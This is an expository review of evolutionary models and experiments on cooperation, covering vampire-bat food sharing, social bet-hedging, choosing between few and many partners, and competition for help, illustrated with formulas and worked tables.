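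Other models keep the network fixed and let cooperators give more to closer friends, much like the power rule described earlier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Relational Diversity Promotes Cooperation in Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, tried this on two Facebook networks, of 769 and 6,596 people, and measured closeness by how many friends two people shared. Cooperation died out when cooperators divided their help equally, and became more common the more they favoured close friends. In the smaller network, two pairs of cooperating best friends were enough to convert everyone. The friends in each pair gave nearly all their help to each other, so they earned far more than the defectors around them, who then copied them. Favouring close friends had no significant effect in an artificial network with the same number of people and links but few shared friends.

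*The Emergence of Relationship-based Cooperation* (Xu and Wang, 2015) models competition between four types of player: those who favour strong ties, those who favour weak ties, those who help everyone equally and those who never help. Players who favoured strong ties took over when their preference was strong enough. However, most of their advantage comes from the model's assumption that players of the same type have stronger ties with one another. Favouring strong ties then automatically directs help towards others who do the same.

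### How bonds grow in Leimar and Bshary's model

Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, simulate a population in which bonds form through helping and the amount of help evolves. The simulation is based on vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed. Individuals live in permanent groups. Each day, a group splits into subgroups, such as bats sharing a roost, and individuals can help only those in the same subgroup. An average individual fails to find food on one day in ten, and can then ask up to two others for help. The parents of each newcomer come from anywhere in a population of at least 4,000, so kinship can't explain the helping.

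Help benefits the recipient much more than it harms the donor. For an individual with average reserves, the model's mortality formula gives a daily risk of death of about 0.35 per cent after a successful search for food and 12 per cent after a failure. A donation of 0.4 units cuts the recipient's risk to about 4 per cent and raises the donor's to 0.7 per cent.

Each donation strengthens the bond. The recipient updates its bond with the donor as follows:

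x′ = x + αu(xₐ − x)/(xₐ − xₛ).

Here x is the strength of the bond before the donation, x′ is its strength afterwards, and u is the amount of help. The individual's inherited learning rate, α, determines how quickly it forms bonds. The starting strength xₛ is 1.25, and the maximum is xₐ. At the start, the fraction equals 1, so the first donation adds αu. Later donations add less as the bond approaches its maximum. With α = 1.2, u = 0.3 and xₐ = 2.25, three donations raise the bond from 1.25 to 1.61, then to 1.84 and then to 1.99.

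The donor's bond with the recipient grows by the same rule, at the donor's own learning rate. Leimar and Bshary suggest that social bonds may have evolved from bonds between mothers and offspring, in which help initially goes one way but both become attached.

Bonds also depend on spending time together. Each individual keeps an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how often it has recently shared a subgroup with each partner. Multiplying x by this estimate gives the effective bond strength, y, which falls if two friends stop meeting.

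A hungry individual usually turns to its best friend but sometimes tries someone else. Its probability of asking a candidate is proportional to eʸ, where y is the effective bond between them. If its effective bonds with two candidates differ by Δy, it asks the closer one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δy)), which is 73 per cent when the difference is 1.

The donor then gives more when its effective bond with the recipient is stronger, following the curve 1/(1 + e^(−8(y − 1.5))), where y is the strength of the bond. At a strength of 1.25, it gives about 12 per cent of what it would give a very close friend. At 1.5 it gives half, and at 1.75 it gives 88 per cent.

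The amount a donor gives also depends on its balance with the partner, which is the total help it has received from that partner minus the total it has given. With typical trait values, a well-fed donor of average quality gives almost its full amount when the balance is zero, half when it has given one unit more than it has received, and about 1 per cent when it has given two units more. Since the most it gives at once is a little under half a unit, it will make two or three unreciprocated donations before cutting back sharply. This reciprocity is much looser than tit-for-tat, so a friend who has had a run of bad luck can still get help.

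Five inherited traits evolve: the learning rate, the maximum donation, the sensitivity to an uneven balance, the preference for subgroups that contain friends, and the eagerness to start new bonds. Eagerness is a temporary addition to the effective bond with a new partner, and it affects both whom an individual asks and how much it gives. Individuals with positive eagerness treat newcomers more like friends, while those with negative eagerness treat them with caution.

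### Who ends up helping whom

Substantial helping evolved in groups of 24 divided into six subgroups averaging four individuals each. Helping considerably lengthened lives, especially those of weaker individuals. Under the mortality formula, an average individual would survive about 66 days without help, and about twice as long if it received 0.4 units after every failure and gave that amount as often as it received it.

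Help was also fairly balanced within pairs. Among partners who had each helped the other at least once, the rank correlation between help given and help received was 0.77. This figure probably overstates how closely partners responded to each other, because pairs that stay together longer build up larger totals in both directions, and the sample leaves out pairs in which only one partner helped.

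Removing reciprocity from the simulation gives stronger evidence. When Leimar and Bshary prevented donors from responding to an uneven balance, very little helping evolved, even in groups of two, where each member has the greatest possible interest in keeping the other alive because it has nobody else to turn to. At least in this model, then, the difficulty of replacing friends does not fully explain why they help each other. Individuals must also give less to those who give them too little.

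Individuals must also be able to tell their partners apart. When they treated all group members alike, helping fell to almost nothing at every group and subgroup size tested, except in undivided groups of eight. Leimar and Bshary conclude that reciprocity and partner choice are the two main mechanisms that sustain help.

The size of the social neighbourhood, meaning the number of individuals who regularly share a subgroup, mattered just as much. In undivided groups of 24, the maximum donation evolved to almost zero. Reciprocity is harder in such groups because a donor has little to gain from helping someone who may never have the chance to repay it. As a rough illustration, suppose an individual makes two requests every ten days and spreads them evenly. It asks each companion about once every 15 days in a subgroup of four, but only about once every 115 days in a group of 24, which is close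 to an average lifetime in the example above.

Individuals could avoid this by always asking the same few friends, but the rule for choosing partners makes that difficult when there are many candidates. If one bond is stronger than all the others by 1, the best friend receives the first request 58 per cent of the time when there are three candidates, but only 11 per cent when there are 23. The model fixes how strongly individuals favour closer friends for a given difference in bond strength. If this preference could evolve, helping might survive in larger neighbourhoods.

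### Why individuals keep adding partners

Leimar and Bshary attribute part of the decline in large neighbourhoods to eagerness. It evolved to a large positive value, so individuals readily asked new group members for help and gave them close to the maximum from the start. An eager individual quickly gains a large network of potential donors, which is useful when an old friend is hungry too or has already given too much. But when everyone is eager, selection reduces how much individuals give to a partner.

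To test this explanation, Leimar and Bshary fixed eagerness at a negative value, so that individuals preferred to ask and help established partners. Considerable helping then evolved in the large neighbourhood, where it had previously disappeared. Individuals formed bonds quickly, and donations started small and grew as the relationship developed.

The generous start that evolved when eagerness could also evolve doesn't quite match what real bats do. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, introduced unfamiliar bats to one another and found that increasingly frequent mutual grooming preceded the first food donations. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the simulation doesn't include grooming. Leimar and Bshary suggest that in real animals, grooming might set the bond's starting strength, in which case their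 model begins after the cautious stage.

In *Modeling the evolution and formation of animal friendship*, Carter (2024) considers the model's assumptions the most realistic he has seen for food sharing in vampire bats. He notes that the simulated animals evolved to build new relationships while needing to strengthen existing ones, which he considers consistent with social bet-hedging. The model therefore provides evidence both for keeping circles small and for adding to them.

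### Who gains from a small circle

The experiment with fixed eagerness shows that a population of cautious individuals can sustain help that a population of eager ones loses. It doesn't show that a cautious individual does better than its eager neighbours, because fixing the trait prevents eager mutants from appearing. When the trait was free to evolve, eagerness spread. Adding partners resembles defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, because each individual gains by enlarging its own network but everyone receives less help as a result.

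Restraint might evolve more easily if groups that practised it produced more of their own future members. In the simulation they can't, because newcomers' parents come from the whole population. This usefully excludes kinship as an explanation, but it also means that the extra offspring of a cautious group mostly grow up elsewhere. Female vampire bats often stay in the group where they were born, so restraint could benefit their relatives. The model doesn't show whether this benefit would outweigh the advantage of being eager.

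Individual selection favoured focusing on one subgroup. Individuals evolved a strong preference for subgroups containing their friends and nearly always returned to the same one the next day, where they were willing to help any permanent member. They had few partners largely because Leimar and Bshary had divided the group into small subgroups. The results are therefore stronger evidence that small circles support helping than that individuals would choose to have few partners.

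Hruschka and Henrich's players, by contrast, evolved to refuse strangers without anyone fixing the trait. The results probably differ because strangers have less to offer in Hruschka and Henrich's model. They come from a pool full of defectors, and a player who already has three reliable friends gains little from a fourth. Leimar and Bshary's newcomers are permanent neighbours who may be able to help on a day when nobody else can. Their model also contains few exploiters who take help from one individual and move on to the next, and Leimar and Bshary point out that initial caution is worthwhile only if such exploiters are fairly common.

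A variant of their model supports this interpretation. When individuals from other groups visited for a few days and then went home, residents evolved to avoid forming bonds with them, and almost no help passed between groups. The same residents still readily formed bonds with new permanent members.

Neither model directly compares individuals who divide the same amount of time differently. Hartman, Salles and Carter made this comparison in *Social uncertainty influences the balance of quantity and quality of cooperative relationships*, using simulated vampire bats that all spent equal time grooming but inherited different ways of dividing it. The bats that concentrated on a few companions could take over the population only when roost membership was very stable.

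## The case for many ties as insurance

An animal's closest partner cannot help it when that partner is also hungry or is elsewhere. According to the social bet-hedging hypothesis, when partners are unreliable, it is worthwhile to shift some time from the best partner to weaker ties. *Social bet-hedging in vampire bats* (Carter, Farine and Wilkinson, 2017) proposed this hypothesis to explain why female vampire bats feed unrelated companions.

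The strongest and most balanced food-sharing relationships among these bats are between mothers and daughters. Feeding a relative also helps copies of the donor's own genes survive, so a bat should prefer to feed her daughter if the daughter repays food at least as well as an unrelated female does. Yet females with close relatives nearby still regurgitate blood for others. Carter and colleagues suggest that a family is too small to rely on. A bat can starve after two or three nights without a meal, and on any of those nights her mother may also have gone hungry or moved to a different roost.

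The hypothesis depends on three conditions. First, individuals must shift their investment towards the partners who return the most. Second, they must benefit from having both more partners and closer ones, and face a trade-off between quantity and quality. Third, a lost partner must take time to replace, because a bat that could replace one the same night would have no reason to keep others in reserve. The difficulty of replacing partners is also part of the case for having only a few, so it can't by itself determine how many an individual should have.

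### Removing a key donor

The evidence comes from an experiment that Carter and Wilkinson first reported in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015). They studied 14 adult females in a captive colony of about 30 bats. In each trial they kept one female away from food for 24 hours, returned her to the colony and recorded how long the others fed her.

The researchers chose a key donor for each female based on four years of earlier trials, which had shown who usually fed whom. For nine females, this was the bat that had given them the most food, and for four it was the bat that had given the second most. The last female's key donor was the bat she herself had fed most. Each female then went through two control trials, in which the researchers excluded a bat that had never fed her, and three test trials, in which they excluded her key donor. They excluded a bat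 either by removing it or by fasting it on the same night, so that it had no food to give.

Females received less food when a past donor was missing, so the rest of the colony did not fully make up for the lost food. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years received more food in the test trials, but well-connected bats might always receive more. In 2017, Carter and colleagues reanalyzed the data to test whether the advantage appeared only when the key donor was missing.

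In the control trials, females that had fed more unrelated females received no more food than the others. In the test trials, each additional unrelated female that a bat had fed was associated with receiving about 56 more seconds of feeding. When Carter and colleagues compared the two kinds of trial, the loss in feeding time between them was about 108 seconds smaller for each additional female fed, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005). They adjusted these figures for the number of earlier trials in which each bat could have fed others.

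Nearly half of the 108 seconds comes from the control trials, where each additional female fed was associated with about 52 seconds less feeding. A loss in normal times would fit the idea of many ties as insurance, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that there was one. The 56-second increase in the test trials is the firmer result.

Carter reports further checks in a blog post, *Latest paper* (2017). The result held after he and his colleagues left out three cases in which the key donor had failed to donate, and it didn't depend on whether the key donor was a relative. It was weaker but still present when they divided the number of unrelated females fed by the number of opportunities (p = 0.049). The post also explains that each female and her key donor were key donors to each other. The 14 females therefore made up seven pairs, four of them mother and daughter, so the two results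 from each pair may not be fully independent.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers controlled which donor was missing but not how many unrelated females each bat had fed. Bats that fed many companions may have differed from the rest in other ways. They may also have given more food in total, and so had more partners without neglecting any. Hartman and colleagues point out that this problem affects field studies in general, because an individual that spends more time socialising can have both more friends and closer ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra partners are useful when the main one is missing, but much weaker evidence that they are worth having at the main partner's expense.

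### The arithmetic of spare partners

Suppose that each of n partners is available with probability p on a night when an individual needs help, and that each one's availability is independent of the others'. The chance that none of them is available is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.6, an individual with one partner finds nobody on 40 per cent of such nights. With two partners the figure is 16 per cent, with three 6.4 per cent and with five 1 per cent. The second partner lowers the risk by 24 percentage points and the fifth by only 1.5.

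These figures record only whether anyone is there to help. An individual that spreads its time more thinly will probably receive less from each partner, and may end up with no more food on average. It can still be better off, because food does the most good when an animal has had none. In Aubier and Kokko's simulation, an animal that has failed to find food and receives r units from others dies of starvation with probability

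2/(1 + eˣ), where x = (r + 0.3)/0.2.

An animal that receives nothing has a 36 per cent risk of dying. Receiving 0.2 units of food lowers the risk to 15 per cent, and receiving 0.4 units lowers it to 6 per cent. An animal with an even chance of receiving nothing or 0.4 units therefore has an average risk of 21 per cent. One that always receives 0.2 units gets the same amount of food on average, but its risk is only 15 per cent.

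Extra partners make help steadier in this way. Suppose that every partner is available half the time, and that an animal's partners would give it 0.4 units between them if they were all there. Its average help is then 0.2 units however many partners it has:

| Partners | Units from each, if available | Chance that none is available (per cent) | Risk of starvation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 21.2 |
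| 2 | 0.2 | 25 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 15.9 |

The risk cannot fall below 15.2 per cent however many partners someone has, so the first three extra partners provide about three quarters of the possible benefit. This supports having several partners but gives little reason to have dozens.

By the same formula, a guaranteed 0.13 units of help carries about the same risk of starvation as the even chance of nothing or 0.4. An animal could therefore give up about a third of its average help in return for steady help and be no more likely to starve.

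The mortality curve in Leimar and Bshary's simulation has a similar shape, falling steeply with the first food an animal receives and then flattening out. The risk to a donor also rises faster and faster as it gives more, so four donors who each give a little face less total risk than one donor who gives the whole amount. Having many donors therefore helps even when all of them are perfectly reliable.

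### When spare partners don't help

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if partners fail independently. If three partners are each available 80 per cent of the time and fail independently, nobody is available on 0.8 per cent of nights. But suppose bad weather stops the whole colony from feeding on one night in ten, and each partner is available often enough on other nights to average 80 per cent overall. Then nobody can help on just over 10 per cent of nights, and adding partners cannot reduce this below 10 per cent. Friends who hunt in the same place may also all fail to feed on the same night, so the most useful spare partner is one whose feeding success is largely unrelated to the first partner's.

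Extra partners also provide no insurance if the ties are too weak to produce any help. In the earlier example, an individual has ten units of time, and companions help only if they have received at least three. If each companion is available with probability 0.6, spreading the time over two instead of one reduces the chance of finding no help from 40 to 16 per cent, and spreading it over three reduces it to 6.4 per cent. With four companions, each receives only 2.5 units, so the chance of finding no help rises to 100 per cent.

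Steady help can be worse than variable help when an animal needs a minimum amount to survive. If the minimum were 0.3 units, an animal guaranteed 0.2 would always die, whereas one with an even chance of getting nothing or 0.4 would survive half the time. The case for insurance therefore depends on the shape of the mortality curve and on how unreliable partners are.

### Insurance and bet-hedging across generations

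Evolutionary biologists normally use "bet-hedging" in a narrower sense. Population growth compounds across generations, so one disastrous generation can cancel the gains of several good ones. A lineage's long-term growth therefore depends on its geometric mean fitness, which is the nth root of the product of its growth rates over n generations. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average whenever growth varies, and the gap tends to widen as the variation increases.

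*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* revisits an example from earlier work, though its main argument, as the title indicates, is that the geometric mean does not measure a lineage's chance of lasting. Parents divide their offspring between two habitats. In the better habitat, numbers grow by a factor of 1.2 in two generations out of three and shrink to 0.7 in the third. In the safer one, they always shrink to 0.98. The two strategies below differ in how many offspring go to the better habitat:

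| Share of offspring in the better habitat | Average growth | Geometric mean growth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.033 | 1.0027 |
| Four fifths | 1.023 | 1.0034 |

Parents who put a fifth of their offspring in the safer habitat have fewer descendants in an average generation, but their lineage grows faster in the long run. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* reserves the term bet-hedging for strategies that raise the geometric mean of fitness but lower its ordinary average. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* adds that playing safe is not bet-hedging if it also gives the individual the highest expected fitness, because then it is the individual's best choice.

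By this standard, the starvation example is not bet-hedging. An animal that accepts a guaranteed 0.17 units of food instead of an uncertain average of 0.2 receives less on average, but its average risk of starving falls from 21 to 17 per cent. Its expected survival rises, so we can explain the choice without considering later generations. Carter and colleagues present social bet-hedging as an analogy with evolutionary bet-hedging, and they expect it to lower the average return on cooperation. They measured food, not survival or offspring, so their experiment can't show whether spreading help lowers average fitness.

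Social bet-hedging in the strict sense would also require many focusers to lose their partners in the same generation. If they lose them at different times, the losses largely average out across individuals with that strategy, and the lineage's growth barely fluctuates. An epidemic could remove many partners at once, but it might remove the spare partners too. The conditions that would make strict bet-hedging important are therefore among those in which extra ties protect least. "Insurance" is a more accurate name for what Carter and colleagues describe.

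### A simulated colony of vampire bats

Hartman and colleagues (preprint 2025, revised July 2026) built an agent-based model to test whether selection would favour this kind of insurance. Each run starts with 24 adult bats, all strangers, placed at random in 12 roosts. Four bats use each of six grooming strategies, and newborn bats inherit their mother's strategy.

Tie strength is a score from 0 to 100 that each bat keeps for every other bat. A bat's score for a companion rises when the companion grooms or feeds it. The higher the score, the more inclined the bat is to roost with that companion, groom it and feed it.

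Every simulated day follows the same sequence, starting with the search for blood. Adults over two years old succeed on 93 per cent of nights, and bats between four months and two years on about 70 per cent. A bat that fails loses roughly 16 per cent of its weight, and one that goes about three days without food dies. Predators also kill foraging bats, at a rate of 0.03 per cent a day. If nothing else killed them, 17 per cent of bats would reach the maximum age of 16.

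Next, the bats choose where to roost. The chance that a bat moves rises with the time since its last move, from 34 per cent after one day to 98 per cent after two weeks. Hartman and colleagues took these figures from observations of wild bats. A moving bat looks for a roost where its scores for the bats already present add up to more than a set threshold, and it can't enter a roost that already holds six adults.

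The bats then groom their roostmates. Each bat's grooming adds a total of 5 points a day to its roostmates' scores for it. Diversifying strategies divide these points equally, while focusing strategies give half to the favourite, a quarter to the next and so on, with the last two roostmates receiving the same amount.

| Strategy | Maximum partners per day | Daily points for the favourite | Daily points for the last partner |
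|---|---|---|---|
| Diversifying 3 | 12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Diversifying 2 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Diversifying 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Focusing 1 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Focusing 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Focusing 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

The table applies only when enough companions are present. When there are too few, any bat, even a diversifier, gives the leftover time to its favourites. For example, a Diversifying 2 bat with six roostmates gives a quarter of its grooming to each of its two favourites and an eighth to each of the other four.

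Finally, hungry bats ask all their roostmates for food, starting with their favourite. A bat that has fed can give away up to 2 per cent of its body weight in small portions, and is more likely to give if it has a high score for the bat asking. Mothers also give milk to their young under ten months old. Bats that survive the day can reproduce once every ten months after their first year. A newborn and its mother have the maximum score for each other, and the newborn has no ties to other bats.

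### Which strategies won

Hartman and colleagues compared six levels of roost switching, from bats that moved only when their roost was full to bats that moved every day. They combined these with two levels of preference for familiar roostmates and three levels of selectivity about whom to feed, and simulated each of the 36 combinations 1,000 times. They ran another 1,000 simulations without predators and 1,000 in which every adult found food, for a total of 38,000. Each simulation lasted up to 200 years, or about 109 generations. By the end, a single strategy had taken over in 77 per cent of the surviving populations.

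More frequent moves favoured more diversified grooming under every combination of preference and selectivity. Diversifying overtook focusing once bats moved on about 3 per cent of days, or roughly once a month. Hartman and Carter estimated in the first version of their preprint, *Social uncertainty influences the optimal balance of quantity and quality*, that simulated bats following the field data moved on 50 to 80 per cent of days. If the model is right, wild bats that switch roosts this often are far above the threshold at which diversifying becomes better.

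The most diversified strategy was not always the best, however. When bats moved at realistic rates, shared food readily and accepted less familiar roostmates, Diversifying 2 won. It grooms up to eight partners equally, and it did better than the strategies that groom up to 12 or up to four. When bats rarely moved and were highly selective about roostmates and recipients of food, Focusing 3 won. Hartman and colleagues found that each of the six strategies was too focused or too diversified for some conditions. Bats had too few donors if they groomed too few companions, but if they groomed too many, their friendships were too weak to bring them food.

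Roost switching also affected whether whole populations survived. When bats gave food readily, populations that moved often survived better than those that stayed. When bats fed only their closest friends, populations needed stable roosts to survive reliably, and in the first version of the preprint those that moved every day consistently died out. All the bats in a run were equally selective, so these results show which kinds of society can last, but not whether a selective bat would do better than a generous neighbour.

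The other two sources of social uncertainty had the same effect as roost switching. Diversifying was more successful when adults sometimes failed to find food than when they always found it, and more successful with predators than without. The evidence for these two effects is more limited, because Hartman and colleagues tested only two values of each source, at one rate of roost switching and with unselective bats. The changes also affected more than the reliability of partners. If every adult finds food, for example, only young bats ever need help, so the whole population needs donors less.

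A bat that stays in one roost meets only a handful of other adults, so it has little chance to use a strategy designed for eight or 12 partners. Switching roosts makes each partner less reliable, but it also introduces the bat to more potential partners. Some of the advantage of diversifying may come from having more partners to choose from, and the simulations don't separate this effect from that of lower reliability.

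### Assumptions that help the diversifiers

The limit on donations is probably the fixed feature of the model that matters most to the result. A bat that misses a meal loses about 16 per cent of its weight, but a donor can give at most 2 per cent of its own. Even a perfectly loyal partner can therefore replace only about an eighth of the loss, and a hungry adult needs around eight donors to recover completely. Hartman and colleagues based the limit on measurements of real bats, so it may be realistic for this species. In a species where one partner can provide everything a hungry animal needs, a few strong ties would be worth more.

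Under the rules, grooming and feeding also raise scores but never lower them. A focuser gains 2.5 points a day with its favourite, so the two go from strangers to the closest possible friends after 40 days together. Further grooming adds nothing, and a young focuser spends half its grooming on its mother, whose score is already at the maximum. If friendships faded without attention, as they seem to in people, the time focusers spend on old friends would do more good.

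Daughters copy their mothers' strategy and begin life with a strong tie to them, so bats with the same strategy are often relatives who feed each other. Kinship can therefore contribute to a strategy's success, unlike in Leimar and Bshary's simulation, and may do so differently for focusers and diversifiers. The stated inheritance rules also include no mutation, so a strategy that dies out cannot return. Each strategy starts with only four founders, so some must disappear by bad luck, which is one reason each set of conditions had to be repeated so many times.

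Other simplifications have less obvious effects. In the model, bats keep the same strategy for life, face no penalty for searching for a roost and do not inherit their mother's friendships. Real animals are more flexible, and several species seem to seek out new companions after losing old ones. Hartman and colleagues also set the rate of roost switching themselves, but they suggest that wild bats might move partly to meet more companions. Such moves would make partners harder to find and so favour even more diversifying. Aubier and Kokko made different assumptions about how young animals form ties, and in their simulation, having unreliable partners favoured focusing instead.

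All the bats in Hartman and colleagues' model are also willing to help, so infrequent meetings can't undermine reciprocity as they might in nature. The size of donations can't evolve either, whereas in Leimar and Bshary's simulation the spread of eager individuals reduced it. A bat's insurance from having many ties depends on how generous its partners are, and Hartman and colleagues' simulations hold that generosity fixed while the strategy of diversifying spreads.

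## The case that competition for help decides

An individual with food to spare can feed only so many others. If it feeds its closest companions first, the value of a tie to it depends on how many others have stronger ties to it. Takano and Ichinose built their simulation around this competition for help. In it, selection favoured focusing on a few ties when help was very scarce, spreading effort across many when help was plentiful, and keeping a few strong ties alongside many weaker ones in between.

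The idea came from records of how people communicate. Takano and Fukuda (2016), in *Limitations of Time Resources in Human Relationships Determine Social Structures*, examined six data sets from social media, online chats, phone calls and text messages. In the four that were large enough to check, people tended to contact others in proportion to how often they had contacted them before. Takano and Fukuda guessed that this habit comes from competition, because helpers can't support everyone and people therefore need stronger ties to them than their rivals have. Takano and Ichinose tested whether such competition could make the habit evolve.

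### Groomers, helpers and places

Each generation consists of 100 groomers, who want help, and M helpers, who provide it. Each groomer first performs 300 acts of grooming, one at a time, and each act strengthens a tie by one. Each helper then helps only the R_c groomers who have groomed it most. If R_c is 5, the groomer who ranks sixth gets nothing from that helper, even if it is only one act behind.

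A groomer's fitness is the number of places it wins, so one with ten places has, on average, twice as many offspring as one with five. Offspring inherit two traits, each with a small random change. The first, q, is the chance that a groomer's next act goes to a stranger. The second, s, determines how the groomer chooses among the helpers it already knows, and can favour strong or weak ties.

Takano and Ichinose varied the number of places per helper from 5 to 50 and the number of helpers from 5 to 200, which gave 400 combinations. They simulated each one 30 times, for 200 generations. Both traits varied widely in the first generation, so selection had a broad range of strategies to act on.

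### The allocation rule

To choose among its existing contacts, a groomer compares each tie with its strongest. Let d be the strength of a tie divided by the strength of the strongest one, so that d lies between 0 and 1. The chance of grooming a contact next is proportional to the height of a beta function, a curve that can rise or fall with d. Constant factors cancel out, which leaves these weights:

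dˢ, if s is zero or more

(1 − d)⁻ˢ, if s is negative.

For positive s, this is the power rule from the section on how players choose partners, with s in place of a. Negative values let a groomer favour its weakest ties. Suppose a groomer knows three helpers, and its ties to them have relative strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When s is 4, the weights are 1, 0.0625 and 0.0039, so the strongest tie receives 94 per cent of the grooming. When s is −4, the weights are 0, 0.0625 and 0.316, and the weakest tie receives most of it:

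| s | Share for tie of strength 1 (per cent) | Share for tie of strength 0.5 (per cent) | Share for tie of strength 0.25 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| −4 | 0 | 16 | 84 |

A groomer with an s of −4 ignores its strongest tie until another is as strong, so its ties stay roughly equal. A groomer with an s of 4 quickly develops one dominant tie.

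When s is 1, partner choice follows the Yule–Simon process, in which an individual approaches a stranger with a fixed probability and otherwise invests in its contacts in proportion to the strength of each tie. Takano and Ichinose regard this as the human-like strategy because it matches the habit Takano and Fukuda observed.

The process can produce very unequal ties from an equal start. Suppose a groomer has groomed two helpers once each and divides its next 98 acts between them in this way. Every final split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one helper receives at least three quarters of the grooming. If the groomer also occasionally meets a stranger, it ends up with a few strong ties and many weak ones. When new contacts are rare, ties twice as strong are about a quarter as common. Four of Takano and Fukuda's six data sets came close to this pattern.

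### Four outcomes

Takano and Ichinose found four kinds of evolved strategy. They explain which one appears by two quantities: the total number of places, R_c × M, and the number of places per helper divided by the number of helpers, R_c/M. The table gives their example of each outcome, along with two measures of competition calculated from their settings:

| R_c, M | Total places (R_c × M) | R_c/M | Groomers per place at each helper | Grooming acts per place | What evolved |
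|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 25 | 1 | 20 | 1,200 | Focusing |
| 15, 45 | 675 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 44 | Roughly proportional investment, many new contacts |
| 5, 200 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 20 | 30 | Roughly proportional investment, few new contacts |
| 50, 200 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 | Many weak ties |

With only 25 places, groomers evolved a high s and a low q, but with 10,000 places, s became negative. The value of s didn't settle in either case, probably because changing it further makes little difference beyond a certain point. In the example above, raising s from 4 to 8 only increases the strongest tie's share from 94 to 99.6 per cent.

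In the two intermediate cases, s settled between 0 and 2. This is a wide range, since the strongest of the three ties would receive 33 per cent of the grooming at s = 0 and 76 per cent at s = 2. Still, the evolved groomers chose helpers roughly in proportion to tie strength and ended up with a few strong ties and many weak ones. The two cases differed mainly in q, as groomers formed ties with all the helpers when there were 45 but with only some when there were 200.

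The ratio R_c/M is useful mainly for telling apart the two intermediate cases, which have a similar total number of places but divide them among different numbers of helpers. It does not measure how plentiful help is, since it is highest in the first example, where help is scarcest.

### How far groomers outbid one another

Having so few places leads groomers to focus on fewer helpers, because they must outrank their rivals to win a place. Suppose there are five helpers with five places each, and every groomer divides its 300 acts equally, giving each helper 60. A mutant that gives 75 acts to each of four helpers outranks all the others and wins four places, while the average groomer wins a quarter of a place. Once the mutant's descendants are common, a new mutant that gives 100 acts to each of three helpers can outrank them. Next comes one that gives 150 to each of two, and finally one that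 gives all 300 to a single helper.

A groomer can offer a helper no more than all of its own time. If equal numbers of groomers choose each helper, 20 compete for each helper's five places. A groomer that divides its time between two helpers ranks below all 20 full-time groomers at each.

When there are more places, the bidding stops earlier. Suppose every groomer gives x acts to each of 300/x helpers. The 100 groomers perform 30,000 acts between them, so each helper has 30,000/(xM) groomers on average. As x rises, this number falls. Once it has fallen to R_c, a typical helper has a place for everyone who grooms it, and a groomer that invests more in each helper only reduces the number it can reach. This happens when

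x = 30,000/(R_c × M),

which is the number of grooming acts per place in the table.

With 200 helpers offering 50 places each, x is only 3, so a groomer can win places with about 100 helpers by grooming each three times. If it gave all its grooming to one helper, it would win one place. With five helpers offering five places each, x is 1,200, four times a groomer's budget, so groomers keep raising their bids until each gives all its grooming to one helper.

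In the intermediate cases, this calculation suggests equal ties with about seven helpers at 44 acts each, or with ten helpers at 30 acts each. Groomers evolved unequal ties instead, probably because they can't coordinate. If helpers with 15 places have 15 groomers on average, some will have 11 by chance and others 19. A single act wins one of the four spare places with a helper that has 11 groomers, but a groomer may need to invest more than everyone else to be sure of a place with a helper that has 19. A mixture of strong and weak ties can win places with both kinds of helper.

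The number of helpers explains the difference in q. Grooming each of 45 helpers once takes 15 per cent of a groomer's budget, while grooming each of 200 once takes two thirds and leaves only 100 acts to build stronger ties. Helpers with five places also have three times as many groomers per place as helpers with 15, so a groomer with a weak tie is less likely to win a place. Takano and Ichinose found that q jumped from low to high between the two cases rather than changing gradually.

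### More time for grooming

Takano and Ichinose also ran the simulation with 100 acts per groomer instead of 300. With the larger budget, roughly proportional investment could evolve at larger numbers of helpers. Based on the formula above, this is probably because when individuals have more time to groom, their competitors do too, so it takes more places before weak ties are enough. With 100 acts per groomer, 45 helpers and 15 places per helper, there are about 15 acts per place. With 300 acts per groomer, it takes 135 helpers to reach the same ratio.

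Primates that live in larger groups tend to spend more time grooming, so Takano and Ichinose suggest that species with very different group sizes might have evolved the same strategy by adjusting how much they groom. But their model doesn't show that grooming time would evolve this way, because they set it themselves and included no penalty for grooming more. If it could evolve, each groomer would gain by grooming more than its rivals. But if everyone tripled their grooming, the number of places would stay the same, and the average groomer would receive no more help than before.

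### A contest for a fixed amount of help

The same is true of the other traits. As long as helpers fill all their places, the average groomer wins R_c × M/100 places, whichever strategy evolves. A successful strategy takes places from other groomers without adding to the total. Focusing in the scarcest environment therefore keeps a groomer from losing places to other focusers, but a population of diversifiers would receive as much help as a population of focusers.

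Game theorists call this kind of competition a Colonel Blotto game. In the standard version, described in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), two players divide fixed budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest takes the whole prize. A predictable division of the budget is easy to beat, so good players usually randomise. Proportional investment has a similar effect in Takano and Ichinose's model because groomers with identical traits develop different favourites by chance. This may be partly why the strategy does well.

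*Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) also covers lottery contests, in which the player who commits less still has a chance of winning or receives part of the prize. In the simplest case, each player's share of the prize equals its share of the total investment.

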